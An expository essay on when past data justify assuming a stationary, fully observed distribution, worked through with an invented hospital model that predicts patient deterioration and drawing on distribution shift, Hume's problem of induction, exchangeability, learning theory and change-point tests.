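# When a Sample Justifies Assuming a Stationary, Fully Observed Distribution

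## What it means to treat a distribution as stationary and fully observed

A statistical model fitted to past cases works on new ones only if they resemble the old ones in the respects that matter for the prediction. Statisticians usually formalize this resemblance by assuming that old and new cases come independently from the same probability distribution. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, notes that Jacob Bernoulli already used this assumption to state his law of large numbers. Leibniz raised the standard objection in his letters to Bernoulli, arguing that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not stay constant. Vovk still calls the assumption the most standard one in machine learning, but he is unsure whether it is a good place to start.

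In this invented example, a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients will deteriorate. It has records of 100,000 admissions over five years. Each record contains inputs X, such as age, blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient went to intensive care or died within 48 hours and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 in 5% of admissions. The hospital trains a model on 90,000 randomly chosen admissions, measures its errors on the other 10,000, and plans to run it on every new patient from next month.

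### The data-generating distribution

The data-generating distribution is the probability distribution P(X, Y) from which the recorded cases supposedly came. It gives a probability to every combination of inputs and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) describes who arrives at the hospital. P(Y|X) is the risk of deterioration for a patient with inputs X, which is the quantity the hospital wants the model to estimate.

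Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such distribution generates data about people, though they allow that it is a useful idealisation for roulette wheels. In their view, talk of a true distribution hides a choice about which people and which years make up the population. They compared models that predict income from US census data, some trained on the latest year and some on the latest four. The tuned models were about equally accurate, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for about 10% of people in the four largest states.

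The objection has force for a hospital, whose patients over one year and over five are different sets of people, but it affects the hospital's decision less than one might expect. Höltgen and Williamson prove a version of the usual learning guarantee for an urn with finitely many cases. For nearly every way of drawing a large enough training set, the error on the draw is close to the error on the rest of the urn. The theorem doesn't use a distribution, but next year's patients have to be in the urn, and the five years of records have to be a typical draw from it. The hospital therefore has to defend much the same claim whether or not it assumes a distribution.

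### From i.i.d. to ergodic

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the cases, each a pair (X, Y). They are i.i.d., independent and identically distributed, when their joint probability is a product of identical factors:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ)

Under this assumption, every case comes from the same distribution, and the cases are independent, so knowing some of them does not help predict the others. Hospital records often violate independence in small ways, for example when a patient returns repeatedly or an infection spreads through a ward.

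Exchangeability is a weaker condition. A sequence is exchangeable when its joint probability is the same in whatever order one takes its members. An i.i.d. sequence is always exchangeable, since a product does not depend on the order of its factors. The converse fails, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a small counterexample with two yes-or-no variables. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have 1/8 each. Swapping the two variables changes nothing, so they are exchangeable. Each variable is 1 half the time, so independence would require 1/4 for every pair. (For infinite sequences the gap narrows: by de Finetti's theorem, as Vovk explains, every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of i.i.d. ones.)

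A process is stationary when its joint probabilities do not depend on the starting time. For every length k and every shift h, the block z₁, …, zₖ has the same distribution as the block z₁₊ₕ, …, zₖ₊ₕ. Exchangeable sequences are stationary, and Hamdan (2019) gives a very short proof in *Ergodic quasi-exchangeable stationary processes are isomorphic to Bernoulli processes*. Moving the first of n cases to the end does not change their joint distribution, by exchangeability. Dropping the last case from both orderings then shows that cases 1 to n−1 have the same distribution as cases 2 to n.

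A stationary process need not be exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence can depend on the order of its outcomes even if it doesn't depend on the date. Suppose a ward is either calm or busy each day. Each state has probability 1/2 on the first day, and the ward stays in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.9. This process is stationary because the probability of any sequence of states is the same whichever day it starts. But it isn't exchangeable, because the sequence calm, calm, busy has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, nine times the probability of calm, busy, calm, which is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

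Whether a single long record is informative also depends on whether the process is ergodic, meaning that the frequency of every finite pattern converges to a constant. Suppose a coin toss, made once before the records begin, sets every patient's risk at either 2% or 10%. The resulting sequence is stationary, and even exchangeable, but not ergodic, because the long-run frequency of deterioration will be 2% or 10% depending on the toss, never the average of 6%. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, does not regard this as a practical worry. Anyone who observes a stationary process observes one of its ergodic components, which here has a risk of either 2% or 10%. Ryabko also notes that frequencies in a stationary ergodic process can converge arbitrarily slowly, so stationarity and ergodicity alone give no error bound for a record of any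 finite length.

Most users also don't need strict stationarity. A flu peak every January makes daily admissions non-stationary, but it is predictable. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the term *concept drift* only for unforeseeable changes, and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the process. The hospital can include the month as an input so that the model learns the cycle.

### Fully observed

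Data are fully observed when they include every variable that affects the outcome and whose distribution could change. A variable that fails to make it into the records is a hidden variable. Call it H. The risk that the model estimates is then an average over H:

P(Y|X) = Σₕ P(Y|X, H=h) × P(H=h|X)

Suppose the hospital never recorded frailty. Among patients with one particular set of readings, a quarter are frail. The frail patients deteriorate 20% of the time and the others 4% of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%, and a good model will learn 8%. If half of such patients are frail next year, the average becomes 12%. The readings look the same and frailty affects each patient as it did before, but the model still predicts 8%, a third below the true risk.

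*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) attributes changes in P(Y|X) that leave P(X) unchanged to this mechanism, which it calls *hidden context*. That does not hold in general, because a treatment can also start to work better. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), Barboza, Barddal and colleagues give a medical example in which disease severity makes patients both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If nobody records severity, it is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the recorded inputs and the outcome.

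The clause "whose distribution could change" matters because no hospital records all of the thousands of things that affect whether a patient deteriorates. Unrecorded factors don't distort the average if their distribution, given the recorded inputs, stays the same.

### What the assumption buys

With i.i.d. cases, the hospital can say how far its measured error rate may lie from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound. For n i.i.d. cases that played no part in building the model, and any margin ε,

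P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 cases, the measured error is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. If the model errs on 8% of the 10,000 held-out admissions, its true error rate is between 6.6% and 9.4% at that confidence level. For 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points. The inequality requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the inner workings of the model.

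It does require independence. If every case appeared ten times in the held-out set, the 10,000 rows would contain only 1,000 independent cases, and the correct margin would be 4.3 points.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the cases came from. Suppose the model errs on 6% of patients under 80 and 16% of older ones, and one patient in five is 80 or over. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 16% = 8%. Then a nursing home opens nearby, and the older group grows to two patients in five. The error rate rises to 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 16% = 10%, which is outside the interval even though the interval was computed correctly. A million held-out cases from the old distribution would have cut the margin to 0.14 points, but the interval would still have estimated the old error rate.

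### Covariate, label and concept shift

The sample comes from the source distribution, and the hospital applies the model to the target distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, and three kinds of shift have their own names.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The nursing home is an example, provided that an 85-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before and there are simply more such patients.
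- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A severe virus makes deterioration twice as common, 10% instead of 5%, but the patients who deteriorate show the same signs in the same proportions as always, and so do the patients who do not.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes. The hospital starts giving antibiotics within an hour to anyone with a suspected infection, and a blood result that used to mean a 30% risk now means 15%.

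These kinds overlap. When a virus doubles the number of deteriorating patients, the same worrying blood result is more likely to indicate deterioration, so label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. The names are still useful because covariate shift and label shift each specify which part of the old distribution still holds. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), however, applies *concept drift* to any change in P(X, Y), so a reader needs to check which factor the term refers to.

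### Calibration and discrimination

An error rate is a crude measure when the outcome is rare. A model that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would err on only 5% of admissions, fewer than the 8% above. Calibration and discrimination describe a risk model better. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 17% risk, about 17% should deteriorate. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above patients who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

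A simplified version of the hospital's model gives only two scores. Of every 1,000 patients, 800 get a risk of 2% and 200 get 17%. Over the five years, 16 of the 800 and 34 of the 200 deteriorated, so the model is exactly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.75.

| Patients | Low score: predicted, observed | High score: predicted, observed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past five years | 2%, 2% | 17%, 17% | 0.75 |
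| Deterioration twice as common (label shift) | 2%, 4% | 17%, 30% | 0.75 |
| High-score patients only (covariate shift) | none | 17%, 17% | 0.50 |

Under the label shift, 68% of deteriorating patients and about 17% of the other patients still get the high score. AUROC depends only on those two proportions, so it does not change. The predicted risks are now about half of what they should be, but a hospital that monitored only AUROC would not detect the error.

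The last row shows the opposite failure. The hospital runs the model only on a ward that admits just high-score patients, selected without regard to anything else that affects their risk. The model predicts a 17% risk for each patient, and 17% of them deteriorate. The predictions are as accurate as before, but they don't help a nurse decide whom to check first.

### Two separate questions

Before relying on the model, the hospital has to ask whether it recorded the variables that matter and whether the process will stay the same. Either condition can hold without the other. If frail patients remain a quarter of those with those readings, and nothing else changes, the 8% figure stays correct even though nobody recorded frailty. Conversely, the hospital might have recorded everything that mattered for five years, and the model could still go wrong when the hospital first buys a drug in the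 sixth. A column for that drug would contain only zeros for the first five years, so no model could learn the drug's effect from it.

The two kinds of problem also become apparent in different ways. Barboza and colleagues distinguish *explicit* drift, in variables the learner can observe, from *latent* drift, in variables it cannot. When the nursing home opens, the new patients' ages reveal the change on the day they arrive. When more patients are frail and nobody records frailty, the admissions data can look unchanged, and the first sign is a run of deteriorations that the model did not predict.

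## What can justify the assumption before any test

The hospital has five years of records and believes the sixth year will resemble them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what reasoning could support such a belief and concluded that none could. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him. Several of the attempted answers still justify something, and the hospital needs to know how much they justify.

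### Hume's argument

Bread has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. Hume thought that this inference relies on a principle, now usually called the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument that any support for the principle must be either demonstrative (from pure reasoning) or probable (from experience). A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, but Hume points out that it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". A probable argument extends past experience to new cases, so it already relies on the assumption that "the future will be conformable to the past", which is what it was meant to establish.

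The hospital needs the Uniformity Principle even if it has a track record in which, each year, it trained a model on the earlier years and the model worked the year after. Those successes are also in the past, so the hospital must assume the principle to expect another. Some philosophers accept this circularity because the argument uses the inductive rule without including it among its premises. But bad rules can be defended in the same way. Under counterinduction, for example, people expect the opposite of whatever has usually happened. Counterinduction has usually failed, so anyone following it should expect it to succeed now. David Papineau defends the circular argument for induction but concedes that it cannot persuade a sceptic. On this view, the argument is a consistency check for people who already trust induction.

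Even the weaker claim that uniformity is likely needs justification, as David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems show. Suppose the hospital treats every possible sequence of future outcomes as equally probable. The next three patients can produce eight sequences, and whatever happens to the first two, the third deteriorates in one of the two remaining sequences. Any model's expected error rate is then one half, however many records it was trained on. To do better, the hospital has to give some sequences more weight than others, and Hume would ask what justifies the weights.

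### Grue

Hume's principle also doesn't specify in which respects the future should resemble the past. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far can't conclude that they will be under 40 on the next one. Nelson Goodman gave a sharper example in 1955 using an invented predicate, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and is observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and is not observed before then. All emeralds observed before that date are green, so they are also grue. The same inductive rule then supports both the prediction that emeralds observed later will be green and the incompatible prediction that they will be blue.

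In a medical version, one rule assigns patients with a certain blood result a 30% risk of deterioration, while another assigns them a 30% risk until 31 December and 15% from 1 January. All five years of records fit both rules equally well, and so would five hundred years of records ending on 31 December.

Most people reject the second rule because it mentions a date. The philosopher John Foster argues that a law restricted to some period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times, and so explains the evidence less well. That may be right about emeralds, but regularities in a hospital often end on a particular date for ordinary reasons, such as a new drug contract or a change of policy. If the hospital starts giving early antibiotics on 1 January, as in the concept-shift example, the rule with the date in it is the correct one. A memo announcing the policy would be enough to justify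 choosing that rule, even though a general preference for rules without dates would lead the hospital to reject it.

### Random sampling

Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 tried to answer Hume by counting samples. In a population of a million patients, at least 95% of all possible groups of 10,000 have a deterioration rate within 1.4 percentage points of the population's, whatever that rate is. (This is Hoeffding's inequality again, which also holds for draws without replacement.) The claim is pure arithmetic, so Hume's argument doesn't apply to it. Williams and Stove then reason that most large samples match their population, so the large sample we observed probably does too, and the population's rate is therefore probably close to the sample's.

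Critics object that the inference works only for a random sample, one in which every group had the same chance of selection. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, examines four proofs by Stove and finds that three refute claims that are not Hume's. The fourth, the sampling proof, depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and Hume's thesis survives once that assumption is stated. Defenders reply that it is enough to have no reason to believe that the selection favoured some members over others, even if nobody knows that the sample is random.

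The hospital does have such a reason, because its sample cannot include patients who have not yet arrived. Suppose the population of interest is the 100,000 recorded admissions plus next year's 20,000. Of all possible groups of 10,000 from these 120,000 people, fewer than one in 10⁷⁹⁰ contain no patient from next year. Any sample the hospital draws today is one of these rare groups, so we cannot infer anything about it from what is true of most samples. Indurkhya concludes more generally that if a population extends over a long interval and the sample comes from a shorter interval fixed in advance, any conclusion about the population is open to a generalised form of the grue paradox, no matter how large the sample.

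Ian Hacking found a different gap, in the last step of the argument. Even if a method is usually right, a particular result from it may not be credible. Suppose a sample gives an interval of 1% to 2% for a hospital's deterioration rate, but national figures show that no hospital has a rate below 3%. The interval must be wrong, even if the method is right 95% of the time. Getting from a sample to a probability for this particular population also requires a prior probability, which the counting argument was supposed to do without.

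Random sampling still works where the hospital can carry it out. The hospital chose its 10,000 held-out admissions at random from the 100,000, so the measured error rate justifies a conclusion about all 100,000. This randomness doesn't depend on an assumption about nature, because the hospital's own random number generator picked the cases. The hospital could also draw past patients at random from every hospital in the region to learn how the model would have done there, but it cannot sample next year's patients this way.

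### Exchangeability

Instead of relying on a physical draw, the hospital might judge that past and future patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption a natural formalisation of Hume's principle, because it treats past and future cases alike.

Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from it. Write y₁, y₂, … for yes-or-no outcomes in a sequence that could continue for ever. If the sequence is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for every n,

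P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where k is the number of patients among the n who deteriorate. These are the probabilities that would result if chance picked a risk θ from μ, once, and every patient then deteriorated independently with that risk. θ is a latent parameter. Nobody observes it directly, but the frequency of deterioration converges to it. (The sequence must be one that could go on without end. The exchangeable pair in the previous section, whose members differ with probability 3/4, has no such representation, because a mixture of i.i.d. sequences makes two outcomes differ at most half the time.)

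In the earlier coin example, every patient's risk is either 2% or 10%, and μ gives each value a probability of 1/2. If 9 of the first 100 patients deteriorate, the odds move from even to about 840 to 1 in favour of 10%, and the probability that the next patient deteriorates is 9.99%. A hundred patients are plenty to identify θ, but even a hundred million would reveal the result of only one toss. They would not show whether the coin was fair, what other risks it could have produced, or what a new toss would give at another hospital or at this one after a reorganisation.

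If a single θ governed all five years, the records contain 100,000 observations that bear on θ but only one draw from μ. If each year had its own θ, they contain five draws from μ, which is still a very small sample.

Judging the whole future to be exchangeable with the past means assuming that the deterioration rate θ will never change. Laplace's rule of succession shows how strong this assumption is. If the sequence is exchangeable and all values of θ are equally probable beforehand, then after k of n patients have deteriorated, the next patient deteriorates with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 5,000 of 100,000 patients, this is 5.001%, and the probability is the same for a patient who arrives tomorrow as for one who arrives in thirty years.

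De Finetti's theorem turns a judgement of exchangeability into a model, but it can't show that the judgement is sensible. The hospital has to argue that it knows of no relevant difference between early and late patients, and staff can check this against what they know of admission rules and treatments. If a new drug arrived in the third year, the hospital can make the weaker judgement that patients are exchangeable within each period, but it then has fewer records for each period and none for the next one.

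### Statistical learning theory

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni used statistical learning theory to try to answer a practical version of Hume's problem, the question of when it is reliable to pick the rule that did best on the data and expect it to do well on new cases. Zhao (2018) argues in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* that their answer fails.

Hoeffding's inequality, as the previous section used it, applies to a single rule chosen before anyone saw the data. A hospital that tries many rules and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose measured error is low partly by chance. If it tries M rules on N cases, the probability that any of them has a measured error off by ε or more is at most 2M exp(−2Nε²). For 1,000 rules and 90,000 cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.8 percentage points.

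With infinitely many rules this bound is useless, so Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with a measure of their flexibility. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. For example, the rules of the form "flag the patient if the heart rate exceeds c" have a VC dimension of 1. With one patient, some choices of c flag the patient and others don't, but with two patients, no choice of c flags only the one with the slower heart. When the VC dimension is finite, the gap between measured and true error shrinks towards zero for all the rules at once as N grows. Under the bound that Zhao quotes, the true error of any of the heart-rate rules is at most 3.8 points above its measured error, again for 90,000 cases and 95% confidence.

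Zhao objects that nobody can tell in general whether the theorem applies. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules expressible in the language of arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite. Zhao's proof also rules out a procedure that may revise its answer several times before settling on the right one. Zhao grants that people can usually tell whether a particular set of rules has finite VC dimension. But Harman and Kulkarni wanted a condition under which induction is reliable, and Zhao thinks the original problem returns as the problem of knowing when that condition holds.

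This objection matters more to philosophers than to the hospital, which measured its model's error on 10,000 admissions not used to build it. The hospital therefore needs only the inequality for a single rule, which doesn't involve the VC dimension. A more serious problem is that an earlier step in the derivation assumes that errors on different cases are independent and identically distributed, which is the assumption the hospital wanted to justify.

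Spelda and Stritecky make this charge of circularity in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*. They separate a model's inferences about individual cases from people's inferences about the settings where they will use it. A test set measures how well the model generalises, but the result applies to a new setting only if people are right that it resembles the old one. Learning theory supports people's inferences by assuming that samples are i.i.d. or exchangeable, which is itself an inductive assumption. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, defend the theorems more modestly, as guarantees relative to a model that the user supplies.

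Spelda and Stritecky think that nobody can justify a claim of reliability here, and propose aiming for optimality instead, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose the hospital has m prediction methods. After each patient it scores every method, and for the next patient it averages their predictions, giving each method a weight that grows exponentially with its past success. If the weights are suitably chosen and the loss function has a suitable shape, the average's success rate after n patients is at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below the best method's. For five methods, that is about 7 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 0.7 after 100,000.

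The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it requires no uniformity of nature. But it is only a comparison, so if all five methods fail in the sixth year, their average fails too. The hospital also has to learn each outcome before it makes the next prediction. And because the weights depend on total past success, a method that led for five years can keep most of the weight long after it starts to fail.

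### Local facts

John Norton answers Hume by denying that inductions have a general principle in common. In his material theory of induction, each inference draws its support from facts about its own subject. Elliott Sober points out that Hume's argument wrongly moves from the claim that every induction presupposes something to the claim that there is one thing every induction presupposes. Without a common principle, an argument for one induction can rest on different facts from the induction it supports, and so avoid circularity.

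This answer fits the hospital's position better than the others because it divides the assumption into parts that different people can defend. Some regularities in the records depend on physiology, and others on habits or rules.

| Regularity in the records | What maintains it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling blood pressure precedes deterioration | Human physiology | A treatment that staff give before the pressure falls |
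| Patients with a blood test at 3 a.m. are at high risk | Doctors order night tests only when they are worried | A policy of testing everyone at night |
| One patient in five is 80 or over | The local population and the ambulance routes | A new nursing home |
| A certain diagnosis code marks severe infection | The coding rules | A revision of those rules |

The hospital can reasonably rely on the first regularity for longer than on the second, even if both were equally stable for five years. A statistical summary of the records would not show the difference, but a night-shift nurse could explain it.

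Local facts need support too. The hospital believes that doctors will keep ordering night tests only when they are worried, because that is what they have done so far. This is another induction, so Hume's circle has become a regress. Norton holds that the regress ends harmlessly, while Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism. Samir Okasha suggests that "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all". Other critics doubt that Norton can do without general rules.

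One or two steps of the regress already help the hospital, because they lead staff beyond the records to facts they can look up, such as next year's drug contracts. A more practical weakness of the method is that staff can list only the changes they think of, so the hospital still needs some estimate of the chance of a change that nobody thought of.

### Finite populations

Höltgen and Williamson think the usual framework starts from the wrong object. *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024), an earlier version of their paper comparing census models in the previous section, gives the example of a lender. Among millions of borrowers, only three share a favourable set of attributes, including a very high income, and two of the three happened to default. If the true distribution is the table of frequencies in the whole population, the true risk for those attributes is 2/3, which no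 lender would want a model to learn and which will change sharply when a fourth such borrower appears.

They add that a person's risk depends on how the person is described. The frequency of lung cancer among people "like you" varies with whether the group is matched to you on age, country or smoking, and with enough attributes the group shrinks to a single person.

A defender of the usual framework can accept both examples. The three borrowers are a problem for anyone who identifies P(Y|X) with the frequencies in an actual population, but many statisticians mean a risk that changes gradually with income, which three borrowers hardly help to estimate. This risk is an idealisation, but so is the distribution that Höltgen and Williamson allow for a roulette wheel, and one can defend both by showing how stable the frequencies are. De Finetti's theorem provides another defence, since someone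 who doesn't believe there is a true distribution, but judges the cases exchangeable, will calculate as if there were one.

Their urn theorem, which the previous section gave in words, has the following exact form. Put l + k cases in the urn and draw l of them without replacement to train on. Let the set of rules have VC dimension h, and let k be at least as large as l, which must itself exceed 2/ε. Then the share of possible draws in which some rule's error on the remaining k cases differs from its error on the training cases by more than ε is less than

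9 × ((2l)ʰ / h!) × exp(−ε²l/4)

The hospital has 100,000 recorded admissions, and another 100,000 will follow. For the heart-rate rules, h = 1, so in more than 95% of the possible draws, no rule's error differs by more than 2.7 percentage points between the two halves.

The theorem counts possible draws without assigning them probabilities. Höltgen and Williamson note that the count becomes a probability if every draw is equally probable, which they describe as a notion of exchangeability. But the hospital's draw was selected by date. It consists of the first 100,000 patients, and it may well be among the other 5%. This leaves the same gap as in Stove's argument. Thinking about finite populations does, however, let one measure how unrepresentative a draw is without inventing a second distribution for it to have come from.

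### Meng's identity

The measure comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of N members, of whom n are in the sample. Let R be 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the others, and let G be the quantity whose average one wants to know. Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the population and σ is the standard deviation of G. The derivation takes two steps. The sample mean is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, so its distance from the population mean is the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. One then writes the covariance as ρ times the two standard deviations, and that of R is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). The identity is exact and holds for any sample, however it came about. (Höltgen and Williamson's version puts the population mean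 first, which should reverse the sign.)

Suppose the hospital's region had N = 1,000,000 admissions over the five years, and the hospital recorded n = 100,000 of them. Half of the region's patients were over 65. Let G be 1 for those patients and 0 for the rest, so σ = 0.5. The hospital admitted 10.6% of the region's older patients and 9.4% of the younger ones, which makes ρ = 0.02. The identity gives a bias of 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so 53% of the recorded patients are over 65, compared with 50% in the region. A random sample of only about 280 patients would typically estimate the region's age mix as accurately as these 100,000 records do, since its typical error is about 0.5/√280 ≈ 0.03.

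The usual 95% margin for 100,000 cases is 0.3 points, so the hospital would report 53%, give or take 0.3, and be wrong by ten times that margin. With a larger dataset, the error would be an even greater multiple of the margin if ρ and the ratio of n to N stayed the same, because the bias would remain at 3 points while the margin shrank. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. His main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation ρ between reporting one's voting intention and supporting Donald Trump, estimated from survey data, was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

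The identity also covers the future if the population includes patients who have not yet arrived. For example, the population could be the 100,000 patients on record plus next year's 20,000, with G equal to 1 when the model errs. If the model errs on 8% of the recorded patients and, after the nursing home opens, on 10% of next year's, its error rate over all 120,000 is 8.33% and ρ is about −0.027. The model's error rate has risen by a quarter, even though most researchers would dismiss a correlation this small as negligible.

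The hospital could not have found that figure in its records, because every recorded patient has R = 1. Meng explains that a sample therefore contains no direct information about its own ρ. He could calculate the value for 2016 only because the election had revealed the true vote shares, and he suggests using the values from individual states as a guide to 2020. The hospital could similarly train models on its earlier years and calculate ρ for each later one. To apply those values to the sixth year, it would have to assume that future years will differ from past ones about as much as past years differed from each other. That is weaker than assuming no change, but Hume's argument applies to it too.

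## Testing whether the distribution changed within the sample

The hospital can check whether its five years of data resemble each other, although no argument could show that the sixth year will resemble them. If the distribution changed in the third year, the training set mixes two regimes, or periods in which the data-generating distribution stays the same, and the hospital would be training partly on patients who no longer represent its current ones. Statisticians have many tests for such changes, but each relies on its own assumptions, and there are some questions that no test can answer.

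### Limits on any test

A test compares a null hypothesis, such as "the records are i.i.d.", with an alternative. Ryabko points out that the alternative has to be a set of assumptions too. Nobody can test whether records are i.i.d. against "anything else", because that includes a distribution that produces exactly the observed records with certainty. If a test accepts the hospital's five years of records as i.i.d., it would also have accepted them had they come from that distribution, and no repetition would have exposed the mistake. The alternative therefore has to exclude such cases. For example, Ryabko shows that a test can separate i.i.d. processes from other stationary ergodic ones when each observation takes one of finitely many values. In his view, people have to choose the alternative rather than derive it from mathematics, and its assumptions have to be simple enough to judge from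 what they know about the application.

The hospital most wants to know whether two sequences have the same distribution, but Ryabko proves that no test can decide this for all stationary and ergodic processes, however long the sequences are. This is true even if the test's average answer only has to approach the right one as the sequences grow. For any proposed test, he constructs a process on which it fails. Two independent runs of this process look alike for so long that the test returns "same". Then, with probability close to one half, one run starts to produce occasional zeros that the other lacks, until the test returns "different". Later the runs look alike again for even longer, and the cycle repeats forever. The right answer is always "same", because both runs come from the same process, but the test's average answer never settles.

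In a variant of the ward from the first section, the ward is still either calm or busy, but it stays in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.9999, so each state lasts 27 years on average. The process is still stationary and ergodic. A five-year record has an 83% chance of showing only one state, but if the ward switches in the third year, the early and late records look like samples from two distributions. Enough data would make this process recognisable, but another process could always switch too rarely for the same data to reveal it. A jump in the records may therefore be a change of distribution or a rare event within an unchanging one. The difference matters little to the hospital, since in either case the recent records are probably the better guide to next month.

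It is easier to locate a change than to tell whether one happened. Ryabko measures the distance between two stretches of a record by comparing how often every pattern occurs in each, with less weight on longer patterns. If there was exactly one change, the split with the largest distance between its two sides converges on the true change point, as a fraction of the record's length. Suppose the deterioration rate was 5% for 40 months and 8% for the next 20. Splitting after month 40 gives a difference of 3 percentage points. Splitting after month 30 gives 5% and 7%, a difference of 2 points, and splitting after month 50 gives 5.6% and 8%, a difference of 2.4 points.

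When the distribution changes several times, what one can find depends on prior knowledge. All of these results require each regime to last for a fixed share of the record, and those in the third and fourth rows also require a known minimum for that share.

| Known in advance | What an algorithm can find |
|---|---|
| There was exactly one change | Its location |
| The number of changes | All their locations |
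| Only the minimum length of a regime | A ranked list with the true changes at the top, but not where the true ones stop |
| The number of different distributions | The number of changes and their locations |
| None of these | Not even whether there was a change |

The hospital will rarely know how many changes to expect, but staff can still compare the dates at the top of the ranked list with the dates of new equipment, policies and coding rules.

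### A single history

The hospital also has only one history to examine. Kom Samo and Roberts (2015), in *p-Markov Gaussian Processes for Scalable and Expressive Online Bayesian Nonparametric Time Series*, argue that a single path cannot refute the claim that a process is stationary around some smooth trend. A polynomial can pass through every observed point, and that polynomial could be the trend.

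Suppose the annual deterioration rates were 5.0%, 5.2%, 4.9%, 5.1% and 4.8%. A fourth-degree polynomial fits all five exactly, but it predicts a rate of 1.0% in the sixth year and −11.3% in the seventh. No data can refute a trend flexible enough to fit anything, and such a trend is useless for prediction. The hospital therefore has to limit the trends it will accept before looking at the data, perhaps to a straight line plus a yearly cycle, and then test the variation that the fitted trend doesn't explain.

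*Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (Shen and Wirjanto, 2015) defines stationarity for a single path. Stationarity is normally a property of a distribution, which nobody observes. Under the paper's definition, any pattern that occurs once must recur with a positive long-run frequency, no substantial part of the path may drift off to infinity, and the path must satisfy a condition corresponding to ergodicity. Almost every path of every stationary process meets these requirements, and any path that meets them does as well as a path can on every stationarity test that satisfies some mild conditions. A path that rises forever fails, as does one with a single peak that it never reaches again. A sine wave passes, because a sine wave with a random starting point is a stationary process.

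These are properties of infinite paths, so five years of records cannot show that they fail. Even if the rate rises every month, the record could be the start of a path that repeats those five years forever, and that path would count as stationary. The definition is still a good guide to what is suspicious, such as a pattern that occurs only once. For example, a laboratory column might be empty until March of the third year and full from then on. A hospital can search its columns for such patterns without a statistical test.

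### Comparing early and late admissions

The simplest test splits the records at a date and compares the two parts. Its null hypothesis is that the cases are independent and all come from the same distribution. Independence removes Ryabko's obstacle because it limits how slowly frequencies can converge. He explains that for i.i.d. yes-or-no outcomes, a test can keep its false-alarm rate at a chosen level and still detect any fixed difference given enough data.

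No sample is large enough to detect every difference, because differences can be arbitrarily small. The hospital has to decide which difference is worth detecting. A test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. At a deterioration rate near 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hospital needs about 30,000 admissions in each part for 80% power against a change of half a percentage point, and about 750,000 for a tenth of a point. With 50,000 admissions in each half, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the two observed rates differ by more than 0.27 points, and it has 80% power against a change of 0.39 points.

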